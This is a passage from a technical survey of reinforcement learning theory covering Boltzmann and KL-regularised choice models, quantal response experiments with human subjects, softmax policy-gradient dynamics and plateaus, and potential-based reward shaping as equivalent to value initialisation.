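Increasing the number of worthless actions from two to a hundred changes the Boltzmann policy a lot but does not affect the KL-regularised one. The reference policy gives the worthless actions a combined probability of 99% in both cases, and how that probability is split among them does not matter. This matters for language models, which can phrase the same wrong answer in many ways. Counting each phrasing as a separate action lowers the probability of the right answer in a Boltzmann model, but has no effect in a KL-regularised model if the phrasings'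 combined reference probability equals that of the original answer.

### Which changes leave noisy behaviour the same

Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that, in a given environment with a fixed β, two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping, next-state redistribution or both. The theorem gives the same condition for the maximum causal entropy policy.

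These changes do not affect a Boltzmann agent's policy, because they leave the advantages A\* unchanged and the policy depends on the rewards only through A\*.

The proof that no other changes are harmless works backwards from the policy to the rewards. If we know β, we can recover the difference between the best action's value and that of any other action a:

Q\*(s, best) − Q\*(s, a) = (1/β) log [π(best | s)/π(a | s)]

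In the three-reward example, probabilities of 62.0% and 37.6% correspond to a difference of 0.1 between the two actions' Q\*-values. If two reward functions produce the same policy, all these differences must match, so their Q\*-functions can differ only by one number per state. Potential shaping can remove that number. The two reward functions then have the same Q\*, so any remaining difference between them is a redistribution.

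Suppose the soft Q-functions of two rewards, under the maximum causal entropy policy, differ by B(s) in each state, whatever the action. In the soft Bellman equation, B(s′) comes out of the logarithm unchanged, so the expected rewards differ by B(s) minus γ times the expected B(s′). This is potential shaping with Φ = −B.

The theorem covers entropy bonuses but not KL penalties. We can extend it by writing the penalised objective at each step as

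expected value of [ r + λ log π_ref ] + λ × entropy

Maximising reward with a KL penalty of weight λ towards a reference policy π_ref is a maximum entropy problem with an extra reward of λ log π_ref. The extra reward does not depend on r, so the KL-regularised policy, like the maximum entropy policy, stays the same only under shaping and redistribution. This result requires π_ref to give every action a positive probability.

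All of these models except trembles predict that rescaling the rewards or changing the gaps between good and bad actions will alter behaviour, even if the optimal policy stays the same. Changing the reward of an inferior action also has this effect. If the rewards 1, 0.9 and 0 become 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the Boltzmann agent's probability of taking the best action falls from 62% to 51%.

Noisy choices also give an observer more information than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues discuss people who compare two courses of events and make more mistakes when the returns are close. With enough comparisons, an observer can infer from the error rate how far apart the returns are, whereas error-free comparisons show only which is higher. The observer must know β to do this, because doubling the rewards has the same effect on choices as doubling β.

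### Tests on people

Economists have tested noisy choice in laboratory games. An action's value in a game depends on what the other players do, so the usual benchmark is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) replaced exact best responses with noisy ones in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses noisily, based on payoffs that account for the other players' noise. With Boltzmann choice, this equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise shrinks to zero.

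A payoff change that leaves the Nash equilibrium unchanged can still change how much players lose by making mistakes, so players who choose noisily should respond to it. Goeree and Holt (2001) tested several such changes in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*. Their subjects, economics students at the University of Virginia, played each game once for money.

One game was the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim a whole number of cents between 180 and 300. Both receive the lower claim, and the player with the higher claim also pays a penalty to the other. Undercutting the other player by one cent is always profitable when the penalty is above one cent, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180. But the penalty affects how much a mistake costs. If the other player claims 180, a claim of 300 earns 175 cents instead of 180 when the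 penalty is 5 cents, and nothing when the penalty is 180 cents.

Goeree and Holt had the same 50 subjects play both versions, with other games in between. With the penalty of 180 cents, close to 80% claimed 180 and the average claim was 201. With the penalty of 5 cents, about the same proportion made the highest possible claim, and the average was 280. The effect remained after repeated play. In an earlier experiment with claims between 80 and 200, the average claim over the last three rounds was 195 with a penalty of 5 and 81 with a penalty of 80.

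Another game shows the effect of an action gap more directly, because the last player's payoff doesn't depend on anyone else's later choice. The first player chooses between a safe move and a risky one that lowers the second player's payoff. After the risky move, the second player can punish the first but loses money by doing so. When punishment cost 40 cents, 88% of first players took the risky move and no second player punished them. When it cost 2 cents, the 25 pairs split about evenly among a safe move, a risky move with punishment and a risky move without it. So about half of the second players who could punish did so, much as a Boltzmann model would predict for such a small gap. Goeree and Holt acknowledge that spite could also explain this, since the risky move had cost the second player money.

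The prediction that adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change choices also received some support. In a game that Goeree and Holt took from the economist David Kreps, 68% of column players chose an option that is not part of any Nash equilibrium. Another group played the same game with 300 cents added to every payoff, and 64% of its column players chose that option. The share of row players choosing their more popular option rose from 68% to 84%, but each group had only 25 row players, so the difference is four people.

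In matching pennies, the row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player chooses Left or Right. Goeree and Holt changed only the row player's payoff when the outcome was Top and Left, from 80 cents to 320 or 44. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time in all three versions, because that keeps the column player indifferent between Left and Right. Row players actually chose Top 48% of the time at 80 cents, 96% at 320 and 8% at 44. These results are weaker evidence about noise in an individual's choices, because the column players changed their behaviour too. Given the column players' choices, Top was the better choice at 320 cents and Bottom was better at 44.

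### Can the models fit anything?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok argue in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2007) that a good fit may tell us very little. They prove that if researchers can choose the noise distribution freely, quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in a single game, as long as every action has some probability. This holds even if the noise has mean zero and is independent across actions.

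For example, suppose an agent chooses between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. The noise on the better action is −2 with probability 0.9 and +18 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero, and the other action has no noise. The better action then appears to be worth −1 nine times out of ten, so the agent chooses it only 10% of the time. We could produce any other frequency by adjusting the numbers.

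The Boltzmann formula is much more restrictive, since a better action must always be more likely than a worse one. But it still has a free parameter, β, and Haile and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate a new value for each version of a game. This would make the prediction about scaling untestable, because if behaviour stayed the same after we doubled the payoffs, we could explain the result by halving β. Studies that held the noise fixed have had mixed results. Fixed noise worked for the traveler's dilemma, but other researchers found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games, and some suggested that the noise varies with the size of the payoffs.

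Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, agree that testable predictions require restrictions on the errors. They restrict the choice probabilities directly instead of choosing a noise distribution. Every action must have a positive probability, and probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs. An action must become more likely when its expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, and actions with higher expected payoffs must be more likely than actions with lower ones. These conditions rule out the example with the 10% frequency.

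Haile and colleagues accept that the conditions are testable and derive a broader test by assuming that the noise distribution stays the same when payoffs change. The test ranks actions by how much each action's payoff minus the average payoff has risen. For any number k, the total probability of the top k actions must not fall. For example, when the rewards change from 1, 0.9 and 0 to 1, 0 and 0, the first and third actions gain relative to the average, so their combined probability should not fall. In the Boltzmann model with β = 5, it rises from 62.4% to 99.3%.

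The same concern applies to trained agents. A test of scaling must estimate β under one reward and keep it fixed for the other. A KL penalty leaves less room for adjustment, because the developer chooses λ and can measure the reference probabilities, but the formula describes the optimum of the penalised objective, which training may not reach. The Boltzmann form may also not be exactly right for people. Skalse and Abate point out that human data differ observably from data generated by standard models of noisy optimality.

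### Predictions

The predictions below apply when β, λ, ε and the reference policy are fixed. The trembling agent ranks its actions by Q\*.

1. Potential shaping with zero potential at terminal states has no effect in any of the models. Neither does next-state redistribution, or noise in the rewards that leaves their expected values unchanged.
2. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect on a single choice or in a discounted task that never ends. When the agent can influence the length of an episode, the constant changes behaviour in every model except trembles, even if the optimal policy stays the same.
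3. Multiplying every reward by a number above 1 makes a Boltzmann agent take the best action more often. For a single choice with a KL penalty, it moves the policy further from the reference and towards the highest-reward answers, unless λ increases by the same factor. It does not affect trembles.
4. Raising the reward of an inferior action, without making it the best, makes the best action less likely in a Boltzmann or KL-regularised choice. It does not affect trembles.
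5. Adding many bad actions can greatly reduce a Boltzmann agent's probability of taking the best one. With a KL penalty, the effect depends on how much reference probability the new actions take from the old ones. With trembles, it is never larger than ε.
6. When several actions are tied for best, a Boltzmann agent chooses them equally often, while a KL-regularised policy keeps their reference proportions. A tiny reward difference between tied actions hardly changes either policy, but it is enough to determine which action a trembling agent prefers.
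7. The starting policy, the order of the training data and the length of training make no difference, except through the fixed quantities. None of the four formulas describes learning over time.

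## What models of gradient learning predict

Unlike the noisy-choice models, gradient training starts from a particular policy and changes it step by step. Theorists usually study this with gradient flow, the limit of gradient ascent with exact gradients as the steps become very small. Time t corresponds to the number of steps times the step size, so 100 steps of size 0.1 amount to t = 10.

### A gap between two actions

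Consider a single choice between two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, and let p be the probability of the better one. As in the corridor, the average REINFORCE update raises the better action's score at rate Δp(1 − p) and lowers the other at the same rate, so the difference z between the scores (which the literature calls logits) grows at

dz/dt = 2Δp(1 − p)

In a softmax policy, p/(1 − p) = exp(z), so p(1 − p) = 1/(exp(z) + 2 + exp(−z)). Substituting this and integrating from even odds gives

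exp(z) − exp(−z) + 2z = 2Δt

Late in training, the first term dwarfs the others on the left, so exp(z) is about 2Δt. The probability of the worse action is then about exp(−z), which means

1 − p ≈ 1/(2Δt)

A Boltzmann agent takes the worse action with probability of about exp(−βΔ), so its error rate falls exponentially as the gap Δ widens. Suppose a Boltzmann agent and a gradient learner each make the wrong choice 1% of the time. Doubling the gap while keeping β and t fixed squares the Boltzmann agent's error rate, to 0.01%, but only roughly halves the gradient learner's, to 0.48%.

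Under the gradient formula, the average reward an agent loses to mistakes does not depend on the gap Δ once Δt is well above 1, which takes thousands of steps when the gap is 0.01. Each mistake loses Δ, and mistakes happen with probability 1/(2Δt), so the average loss is 1/(2t). In the corridor's top cell, an agent trained for that long under the two-exit reward would make 81 times as many mistakes as one trained under the goal-only reward, but each would lose 1/81 as much reward.

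Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) that this 1/t pattern is general. For K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, a uniform start and a step size of 2/5, the average loss after t steps is at most 5K²/t. The loss is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), even with a step size of 1, so exact gradients cannot make it shrink faster than 1/t.

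### Dividing out the slow factor

Gradient flow slows because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as mistakes become rarer. The natural policy gradient removes this factor by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. With two actions and z as the only parameter, the gradient is Δp(1 − p) and the Fisher information is p(1 − p), so the natural gradient is their ratio, Δ. If the policy starts at even odds, z equals Δt at time t, and the worse action's probability falls as exp(−Δt).

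With more actions, each score rises at a rate equal to that action's reward, up to a constant shared by all of them. If π₀ is the starting policy, the policy at time t is

π_t(a) = π₀(a) exp(t r(a)) / Z

*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same formula by removing the factor π(a) from the ordinary update. If the starting policy is uniform, the formula gives a Boltzmann policy with β = t. Otherwise it gives the KL-regularised optimum with the starting policy as reference and λ = 1/t. So for a single choice, the noisy-choice formulas describe natural gradient training exactly at every moment, but they describe ordinary gradient training poorly. The table gives the worse action's probability when the two actions start out equally likely. Only the product Δt matters, so moving down a column can mean a longer run or a wider gap.

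| Δt | Approximation 1/(2Δt) | Gradient flow | Natural gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 27% |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 5% | 6.4% | 0.005% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 0.0000002% |

In a task with several states, each step of natural policy gradient multiplies the probability of an action by exp(ηQ(s, a)) and renormalises. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives this update from the Fisher matrix. Q is the current policy's Q-function, so it changes as the agent learns. After many steps from a uniform start, the agent has a Boltzmann policy based on the sum of the Q-functions from every step, and this sum may rank actions differently from Q\*. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) describes the same update as a KL-regularised choice, in which each new policy maximises η times the expected Q-value minus the KL divergence from the previous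 policy.

The size of the gaps between action values matters less as the step size grows. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that the update then approaches a greedy choice of the action with the highest current value, and that choice depends only on the order of the values.

When ordinary gradient training includes an entropy bonus, the Boltzmann formula describes the final policy but not the policies along the way. Mei and colleagues show that, for a single choice and a bonus of weight τ, the policy converges exponentially fast to the Boltzmann policy with β = 1/τ.

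### The three-action trap

With two actions, a smaller gap only slows learning down. A third action can make the agent learn the wrong thing first. In gradient flow, the score of each action changes at the rate

dθ(a)/dt = π(a) × (r(a) − average reward under the current policy)

Suppose an agent starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.49 for actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward is 0.46. If we lower the second reward from 0.9 to 0, the first action is still the only best one, but the average reward falls to 0.01 and the first updates look like this:

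| Action | Starting probability | Update with rewards 1, 0.9, 0 | Update with rewards 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (best) | 0.01 | +0.0054 | +0.0099 |
| Second | 0.50 | +0.2200 | −0.0050 |
| Third | 0.49 | −0.2254 | −0.0049 |

So lowering the second action's reward reverses the early change in its probability, even though the best policy stays the same. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the second action gains nearly all of the third action's probability, and the best action's probability falls from 1% to about 0.03%. The best action does not reach 50% until about t = 34,000, compared with about t = 72 when the rewards are 1, 0 and 0.

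Natural gradient flow from the same start takes until t = 39 with the first set of rewards and t = 4.6 with the second. The high second reward still slows learning, but by a factor of about 8 instead of nearly 500, and the best action's probability never falls.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the trap to the worst actions. These pull the average reward below that of the second-best action, which gives the second-best action a positive advantage. Since the agent takes that action often, its score rises almost at full speed, while the best action has a larger advantage but hardly any probability to multiply it by. Close to the point where the agent always takes the second action, the best action's score grows faster only if

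π(first)/π(third) ≥ (r(second) − r(third)) / [2 (r(first) − r(second))]

In the example, the right-hand side is 4.5 and the ratio starts at 0.02. This threshold rises as the gap at the top narrows.

Mei and Osband's remedy keeps the reward and the softmax policy but changes the gradient. It gives little weight to actions that are both rare and worse than average, since these actions reinforce the wrong choice. For the limiting version, which ignores every action with a negative advantage, they prove that the time needed to leave such a region grows only logarithmically as the initial probability of the best action shrinks. The trap therefore depends on the combination of reward, starting policy and update rule.

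### How long a plateau can last

Small differences in the starting policy can greatly change how long learning takes. Mei and colleagues ran exact softmax policy gradient on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from action probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second action.

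*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* shows that, for any step size up to 1, some starting policies keep the agent near a suboptimal action for at least C/(Δ × π(best)) steps, where π(best) is the best action's initial probability and C is a constant. In 20 runs with six actions and random rewards and starting policies, some reached the best action quickly, while others stayed near a worse one and took orders of magnitude longer. Larger steps and normalised gradients did not solve the problem.

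This bound concerns policies that already start in a bad region. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how a policy gets there. They prove that an output with a mediocre reward can attract probability and stall gradient flow for an arbitrarily long time if it starts more likely than the best output. Giving such an output a reward below its true value can speed up learning. They also show that changing the rewards of very unlikely outputs hardly affects the policy, but for longer training, the guarantee covers only outputs that are exponentially less likely.

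For a single choice, a uniform start avoids the trap. Mei and colleagues show that the best action's probability then only increases. This guarantee doesn't hold with several states. Suppose the corridor agent picks at random in every cell under the two-exit reward. Going down from the top cell is then worth 0.61, because the agent will often wander back up, while the top exit is worth 0.8. The first updates make the agent more likely to take the top exit, even though Q\* is higher for going down, and the agent must unlearn this once it has mastered the lower cells.

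*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a long chain of states in which this happens repeatedly. The best action in each state leads back along the chain and gives no immediate reward, while the alternatives give about 0.5. Until the agent has learned to act well in the earlier states, the best action is worth less than the immediate reward from the alternatives, so its probability falls and later has to recover from a very low level. The time a state needs is at least roughly the time needed by the state two places earlier, raised to the power of 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the state four places later takes over 5 million.

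The resulting bound applies to discounts above 0.96, with exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and at most three actions per state. In a task with S states, the number of steps needed to bring the average loss down to 0.07 is at least

(c₁/η) × S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

for some constants c₁ and c₂. We could set all the immediate payoffs of about 0.5 to zero without changing the optimal policy.

Li and colleagues designed this example as a worst case, so it does not show that ordinary tasks are this slow. It does show that softmax policy gradient has no general guarantee of finishing in a reasonable time. Natural policy gradient has such a guarantee, with a number of steps that does not depend on the number of states. Li and colleagues see this as a reason for the practical success of PPO, which they count as a natural-gradient method. But PPO takes clipped steps along the ordinary gradient,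 so the exact formulas for natural gradients apply to it only loosely.

### Training as a posterior weighted by regret

Gradient flow follows one policy from its starting point. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, instead treat training as if it drew the network's parameters from a probability distribution that sharpens as experience accumulates. This extends singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The regret G of a policy is the best achievable expected return minus the policy's own. After n episodes, the probability density of parameters w is proportional to

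φ(w) exp(−n G_n(w))

where φ is a prior distribution and G_n is the regret estimated from the episodes. Statisticians call such a distribution a posterior.

A policy can do well under this distribution by having low regret or by occupying a lot of parameter space. Around a given solution, the volume of parameters whose regret is within ε of it shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. A low λ means that many nearby settings work almost as well, so Elliott and colleagues use λ as a measure of complexity. With n episodes, only parameters within about 1/n of the solution's regret carry much weight, and their volume is about n^(−λ). The total weight of the region is therefore about exp(−nG) × n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is

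nG + λ log n

The region with the lowest value wins. Since n grows faster than log n, low regret wins eventually, but a simpler policy with higher regret can win first. If the two policies differ by δG in regret and δλ in complexity, the switch comes when

n / log n = δλ/δG

With δλ = 98 and δG = 0.1, for example, the simpler policy is favored for about the first 8,900 episodes. Doubling the regret difference, δG, to 0.2 shortens this period to about 4,100 episodes.

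Elliott and colleagues tested this account with a convolutional network trained by REINFORCE. A mouse moves around an 11 × 11 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. Training typically went through three stages separated by sharp transitions. The mouse first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed reliably for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest path. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell at each transition while the estimated λ rose. Across 25 runs with the same settings, λ averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

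They also varied the discount, which in this task leaves the optimal policies unchanged because the shortest path is always best. A two-step detour reduces the return by about 6% at a discount of 0.97 and 2% at 0.99. The agents took longer to reach the second stage at higher discounts, as expected from the smaller difference in regret. In two of the settings with a discount of 0.99, the agents went directly from the first stage to the third.

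Gradient flow also predicts slower learning with smaller differences, and long plateaus followed by sudden improvement occur even in the three-action trap, which has no network. The rise in λ is better evidence for the posterior model, since gradient flow makes no prediction about it. But λ drifted downwards within the third stage while the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how the posterior relates to the path of stochastic gradient descent.

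A clearer test would vary the starting policy. In the posterior model, the starting policy can affect learning only through the prior, whose influence becomes negligible as n grows. But in the three-action trap, the starting policy determines whether learning takes a hundred steps or thousands.

### Predictions for each kind of change

All three models make the same prediction for potential shaping with zero potential at terminal states. Exact gradients depend on the reward only through advantages, and shaping changes neither the advantages nor the regret of any episode.

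Models of gradient learning disagree about what happens when two actions are equally good and better than average. Ordinary gradient flow raises the score of the more likely action faster, so its lead grows. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves this for a model that mixes several fixed behaviours and learns only their weights. Natural gradient flow raises both scores equally, which preserves the initial ratio of the two actions' probabilities.

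Adding bad actions lengthens ordinary gradient training roughly in proportion to their number. From a uniform start with one action worth 1 and the rest worth 0, the best action reaches 50% at t = 1.9 if there are two bad actions and at t = 108 if there are a hundred. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves a lower bound of the same form for learning from data that another policy collected. Natural gradient flow reaches 50% at t = 0.7 with two bad actions and t = 4.6 with a hundred. Much of the delay in ordinary gradient training comes from the best action's lower starting probability. If the best action starts at 1% in both cases, splitting the remaining 99% among 99 bad actions instead of two raises the time from 72 to 107.

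| Change or condition | Gradient flow | Natural gradient flow | Regret-weighted posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Every reward multiplied by c > 1 | Same path, c times faster | Same path, c times faster | Switches to lower regret come earlier |
| Higher reward for an inferior action | Can cause a long detour | Slower progress | Later switch if the simpler policy benefits |
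| Two-action gap doubled, late in training | Error rate halved | Error rate squared | Earlier switch to the better action if it is more complex |
| Two policies tied for best | The likelier one pulls ahead | The initial ratio persists in a single choice | The one with lower λ wins |

### What changes in a neural network

Gradient-flow calculations assume exact gradients, very small steps and a separate score for every action in every state. Training a neural network violates all three assumptions to some extent.

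Training on samples can make the trap worse. The exact gradient always includes a small push towards the best action, but a sampled gradient usually contains no information about it. In the three-action example, the best action starts with a probability of 1%, so a group of 64 sampled answers contains it about 47% of the time. Once its probability has dropped to 0.03%, only one group in fifty contains it.

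Shared parameters matter more, because an update for one output then changes the scores of others. Shang and colleagues calculate this effect for policies in which each output y has a fixed feature vector φ(y), and its score is the inner product of that vector with the parameters. In gradient flow,

d score(y)/dt = π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where the sum runs over all other outputs z. The first term is the update from before, scaled by the length of the feature vector, and the sum collects what spills over from similar outputs. Suppose all feature vectors in the three-action example have length 1, and those of the first and third actions have an inner product of 0.5, while the second is unrelated to both. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the best action's first update is 0.0054 − 0.5 × 0.2254, or about −0.107, so its score now falls. If it resembled the second action instead,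 the update would be about +0.115. Similarity between outputs can therefore deepen the trap or get the agent out of it, and the rewards alone do not determine which.

Eventually reaching the optimum is also guaranteed only under certain conditions. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) recovers the guarantee for problems with a single choice and sampled gradients, but only under conditions on the features. For learning from another policy's data, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* constructs cases where the number of local maxima grows exponentially with the number of actions. For networks with one extremely wide hidden layer, *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks* (2020) argues that if training converges, it must converge to an optimum, under assumptions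 about the starting parameters that practical networks may not meet.

Some of the theory also applies to language models. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a model with the same rewards as the three-action trap, earning 1 for a correct answer, an intermediate reward for a fallback response and 0 for an error. As the model comes to produce one kind of outcome almost every time, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others. The proof covers language models that generate text token by token, provided the gradients of their scores are bounded. In practice, the results depended so heavily on the starting model and the size of the rewards that each combination of model and task needed its own tuning.

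Mei and Osband's correction works for separate scores, but they give an exact counterexample showing that it can fail when states share parameters and need opposite updates. They also tested it on a network rewarded for correctly labeling images of handwritten digits. From bad starting points, the network still recovered faster with the correction than with ordinary policy gradient.

Elliott and colleagues' posterior model allows shared parameters from the outset, but it assumes that no episode can earn more than the optimal expected return from its starting state. This holds in the cheese task, where moves have fixed results, but fails wherever chance can raise an episode's return above that expected value. Their formula is meant to explain plateaus, which are stopping points that are not global optima, but it requires an extra condition at every such point.

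## Adding a constant or a potential

Potential shaping does not change a Boltzmann policy or a maximum entropy policy, and neither does adding a constant to every reward in a discounted task that never ends. Exact gradient training also follows the same path with or without these changes. But real agents start with wrong value estimates and learn from samples. Adding a constant or a potential changes how far the starting estimates are from the correct values and how a single sample changes the policy. Either effect can determine whether an agent learns a task in the time available.

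### Shaping as a different starting table

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards and starts from a table of estimates Q₀(s, a). The other receives only the original rewards, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Wiewiora proves that if both agents have the same experiences, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

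The proof needs only the bracket in the Q-learning update. Suppose the plain agent's table is still exactly Φ(s) above the shaped agent's table Q. Then the plain agent's bracket is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

= r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second line is the bracketed term in the shaped agent's update. Both entries change by the same amount, so the tables still differ by Φ(s) at the next update.

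The two agents also act alike. Greedy, ε-greedy and Boltzmann selection depend only on the differences between action values in a state, and the offset Φ(s) between the two agents is the same for every action there. Wiewiora adds that the result extends to other methods that learn from one-step predictions, such as Sarsa.

In the goal-only corridor, we can use the optimal values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 as potentials and set η to 1. A shaped agent that starts from zero and moves up from the middle cell gets a reward of −0.171, so its estimate for that move falls to −0.171. A plain agent that starts from the optimal values lowers its estimate for the same move from 0.9 to 0.729, also a fall of 0.171. Both now prefer to go down. Either agent can learn the task from one wrong move in each cell, whereas a plain agent that starts from zero must first pass the value of the goal back through the cells.

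*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because they require both agents to see the same sequence of samples. This objection seems weak for tabular agents. The two agents choose each action with the same probability, so they are equally likely to go through any given sequence. However, the equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, even though the optimal policies stay the same.

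### Optimistic and pessimistic starts

If shaping only changes the initial value estimates, its benefit depends on how good those estimates are. Wiewiora notes that an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal when the initial estimates are below the optimal values, but only polynomial time when they are above the optimal values and the environment is deterministic.

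Adding a constant c to every reward in a continuing task is a special case of potential shaping, so it has the same effect as lowering every initial value estimate by c/(1 − γ). Initial estimates of zero therefore become more pessimistic if c is positive and more optimistic if it is negative.

Suppose an agent in a single-state task chooses repeatedly between two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0.5. Its estimates start at zero, with η = 1 and ε = 0.1, and it tries the worse action first. Its estimate for that action rises to 0.5, while the estimate for the better action stays at 0. The agent will now try the better action only when it explores, and it takes 20 steps on average to do so. If we subtract 2 from every reward, the first trial instead lowers the estimate for the worse action to −1.5. The untried action, still at 0, becomes the greedy choice, and the agent takes it on the next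 step with probability 0.95.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general condition for shaping to guide early exploration. When all estimates start at Q_init, the first update raises an estimate if the reward is above (1 − γ)Q_init and lowers it if the reward is below. The reward must therefore be above this threshold for moves to states with higher potential and below it for other moves.

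One test used a 25 × 25 grid with the optimal values as potentials. This should be the best possible guidance, since every correct move then earns 0 and every mistake earns less. Nevertheless, the agent failed to converge within 100,000 steps when all estimates started at 1 or at −1. At 1, every action initially turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. At −1, some wrong moves turn out better than estimated, so the agent starts to repeat them. Starting at 0 led to quick convergence, but the agent took longer to settle because correct moves and untried ones both had an estimate of 0. Starting slightly below 0 fixed this.

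In a further experiment, Müller and Kudenko based the potential on distance to the goal and shifted it by a constant b/(γ − 1) in every non-terminal state. This adds b to the reward for each step that does not end the episode. To cancel the effect of the starting estimates and of the ordinary reward per step r, they set

b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

The runs used starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, only the runs with the matching shift reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The others did not improve at all, although every shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

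With a reward of −1 per step, even the matching shift was unreliable. Some runs converged very quickly and others did not converge within the training budget. With γ = 0.95 and values initialized to zero, the matching b is 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. Since the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, the last transition gives about 20 extra reward. The experiments cut episodes off after 250 steps, so the agent could receive this extra reward in an arbitrary cell. Some agents then kept returning to the cell where an earlier episode had been cut off.

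The best policy is still guaranteed to be unchanged in these runs. Müller and Kudenko expect that with unlimited training the agents would reach the real goal often enough to learn the right values. But the choice of constant determined whether the agents solved the task within the training budget.

### What carries over to neural networks

Wiewiora's proof assumes that each update changes only one table entry. A neural network shares its parameters among all states, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

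The equivalence still holds in a limited form. Suppose the plain agent's estimate is the network's output plus a fixed term Φ(s) that training cannot adjust. The bracketed terms and gradients in its updates are then the same as the shaped agent's, so both networks' weights follow the same path. Pretraining a network until its output resembles Φ is not equivalent, because that network would start with different weights and therefore have different gradients from the first update on.

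Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, argue that adding a constant to the reward effectively shifts a neural network's initial value estimates, just as it does a table's. They assume that the network's predictions stay near zero for actions the agent has rarely tried. Müller and Kudenko are more cautious, because training on visited states can also change the estimates for states the agent has never seen. Optimistic initial estimates could then fade before the agent has acted on them.

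Sun and colleagues' experiments mostly matched the predictions of the table-based account. In offline learning, where the agent trains on a fixed dataset and cannot test its guesses, pessimism about unfamiliar actions should help. Adding a positive constant improved two existing algorithms, BCQ and CQL, and adding a negative one made them worse. In exploration tasks, subtracting 0.5 from every reward helped DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

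Sun and colleagues also found that a curiosity bonus can discourage exploration. Random network distillation adds a bonus for unfamiliar states. Every state is unfamiliar at the start of training, so the bonus is close to a positive constant, which makes DQN's initial value estimates of zero pessimistic. DQN performed worse with this bonus than without it. When they subtracted a large enough constant to keep the bonus negative, it performed better than plain DQN.

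These exploration results do not isolate the effect of the starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko point out that Sun and colleagues' analysis leaves out the requirement of zero potential at terminal states. In a maze whose only exit is the goal, a two-step detour near the exit lowers the return by nearly 1 more when each step carries a penalty of 0.5. The constant therefore widens the action gaps as well as making the starting estimates more optimistic.

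Müller and Kudenko set terminal potentials to zero in their tests with DQN. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. The potential was higher when the pole was closer to vertical. With a shift b of zero or below, the agent reliably learned faster and reached a better policy than it did without shaping. With b above zero, its performance stayed close to zero.

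In Mountain Car, a car must build up speed in a valley to reach the top of a hill, and it receives a reward of −1 per step. The potential was the car's speed, which is an imperfect guide because the car must slow down to change direction. Only shifts of 0 and 1 produced policies that reliably solved the task, and a shift of 1 produced the best ones. The unshaped agent did not solve it reliably.

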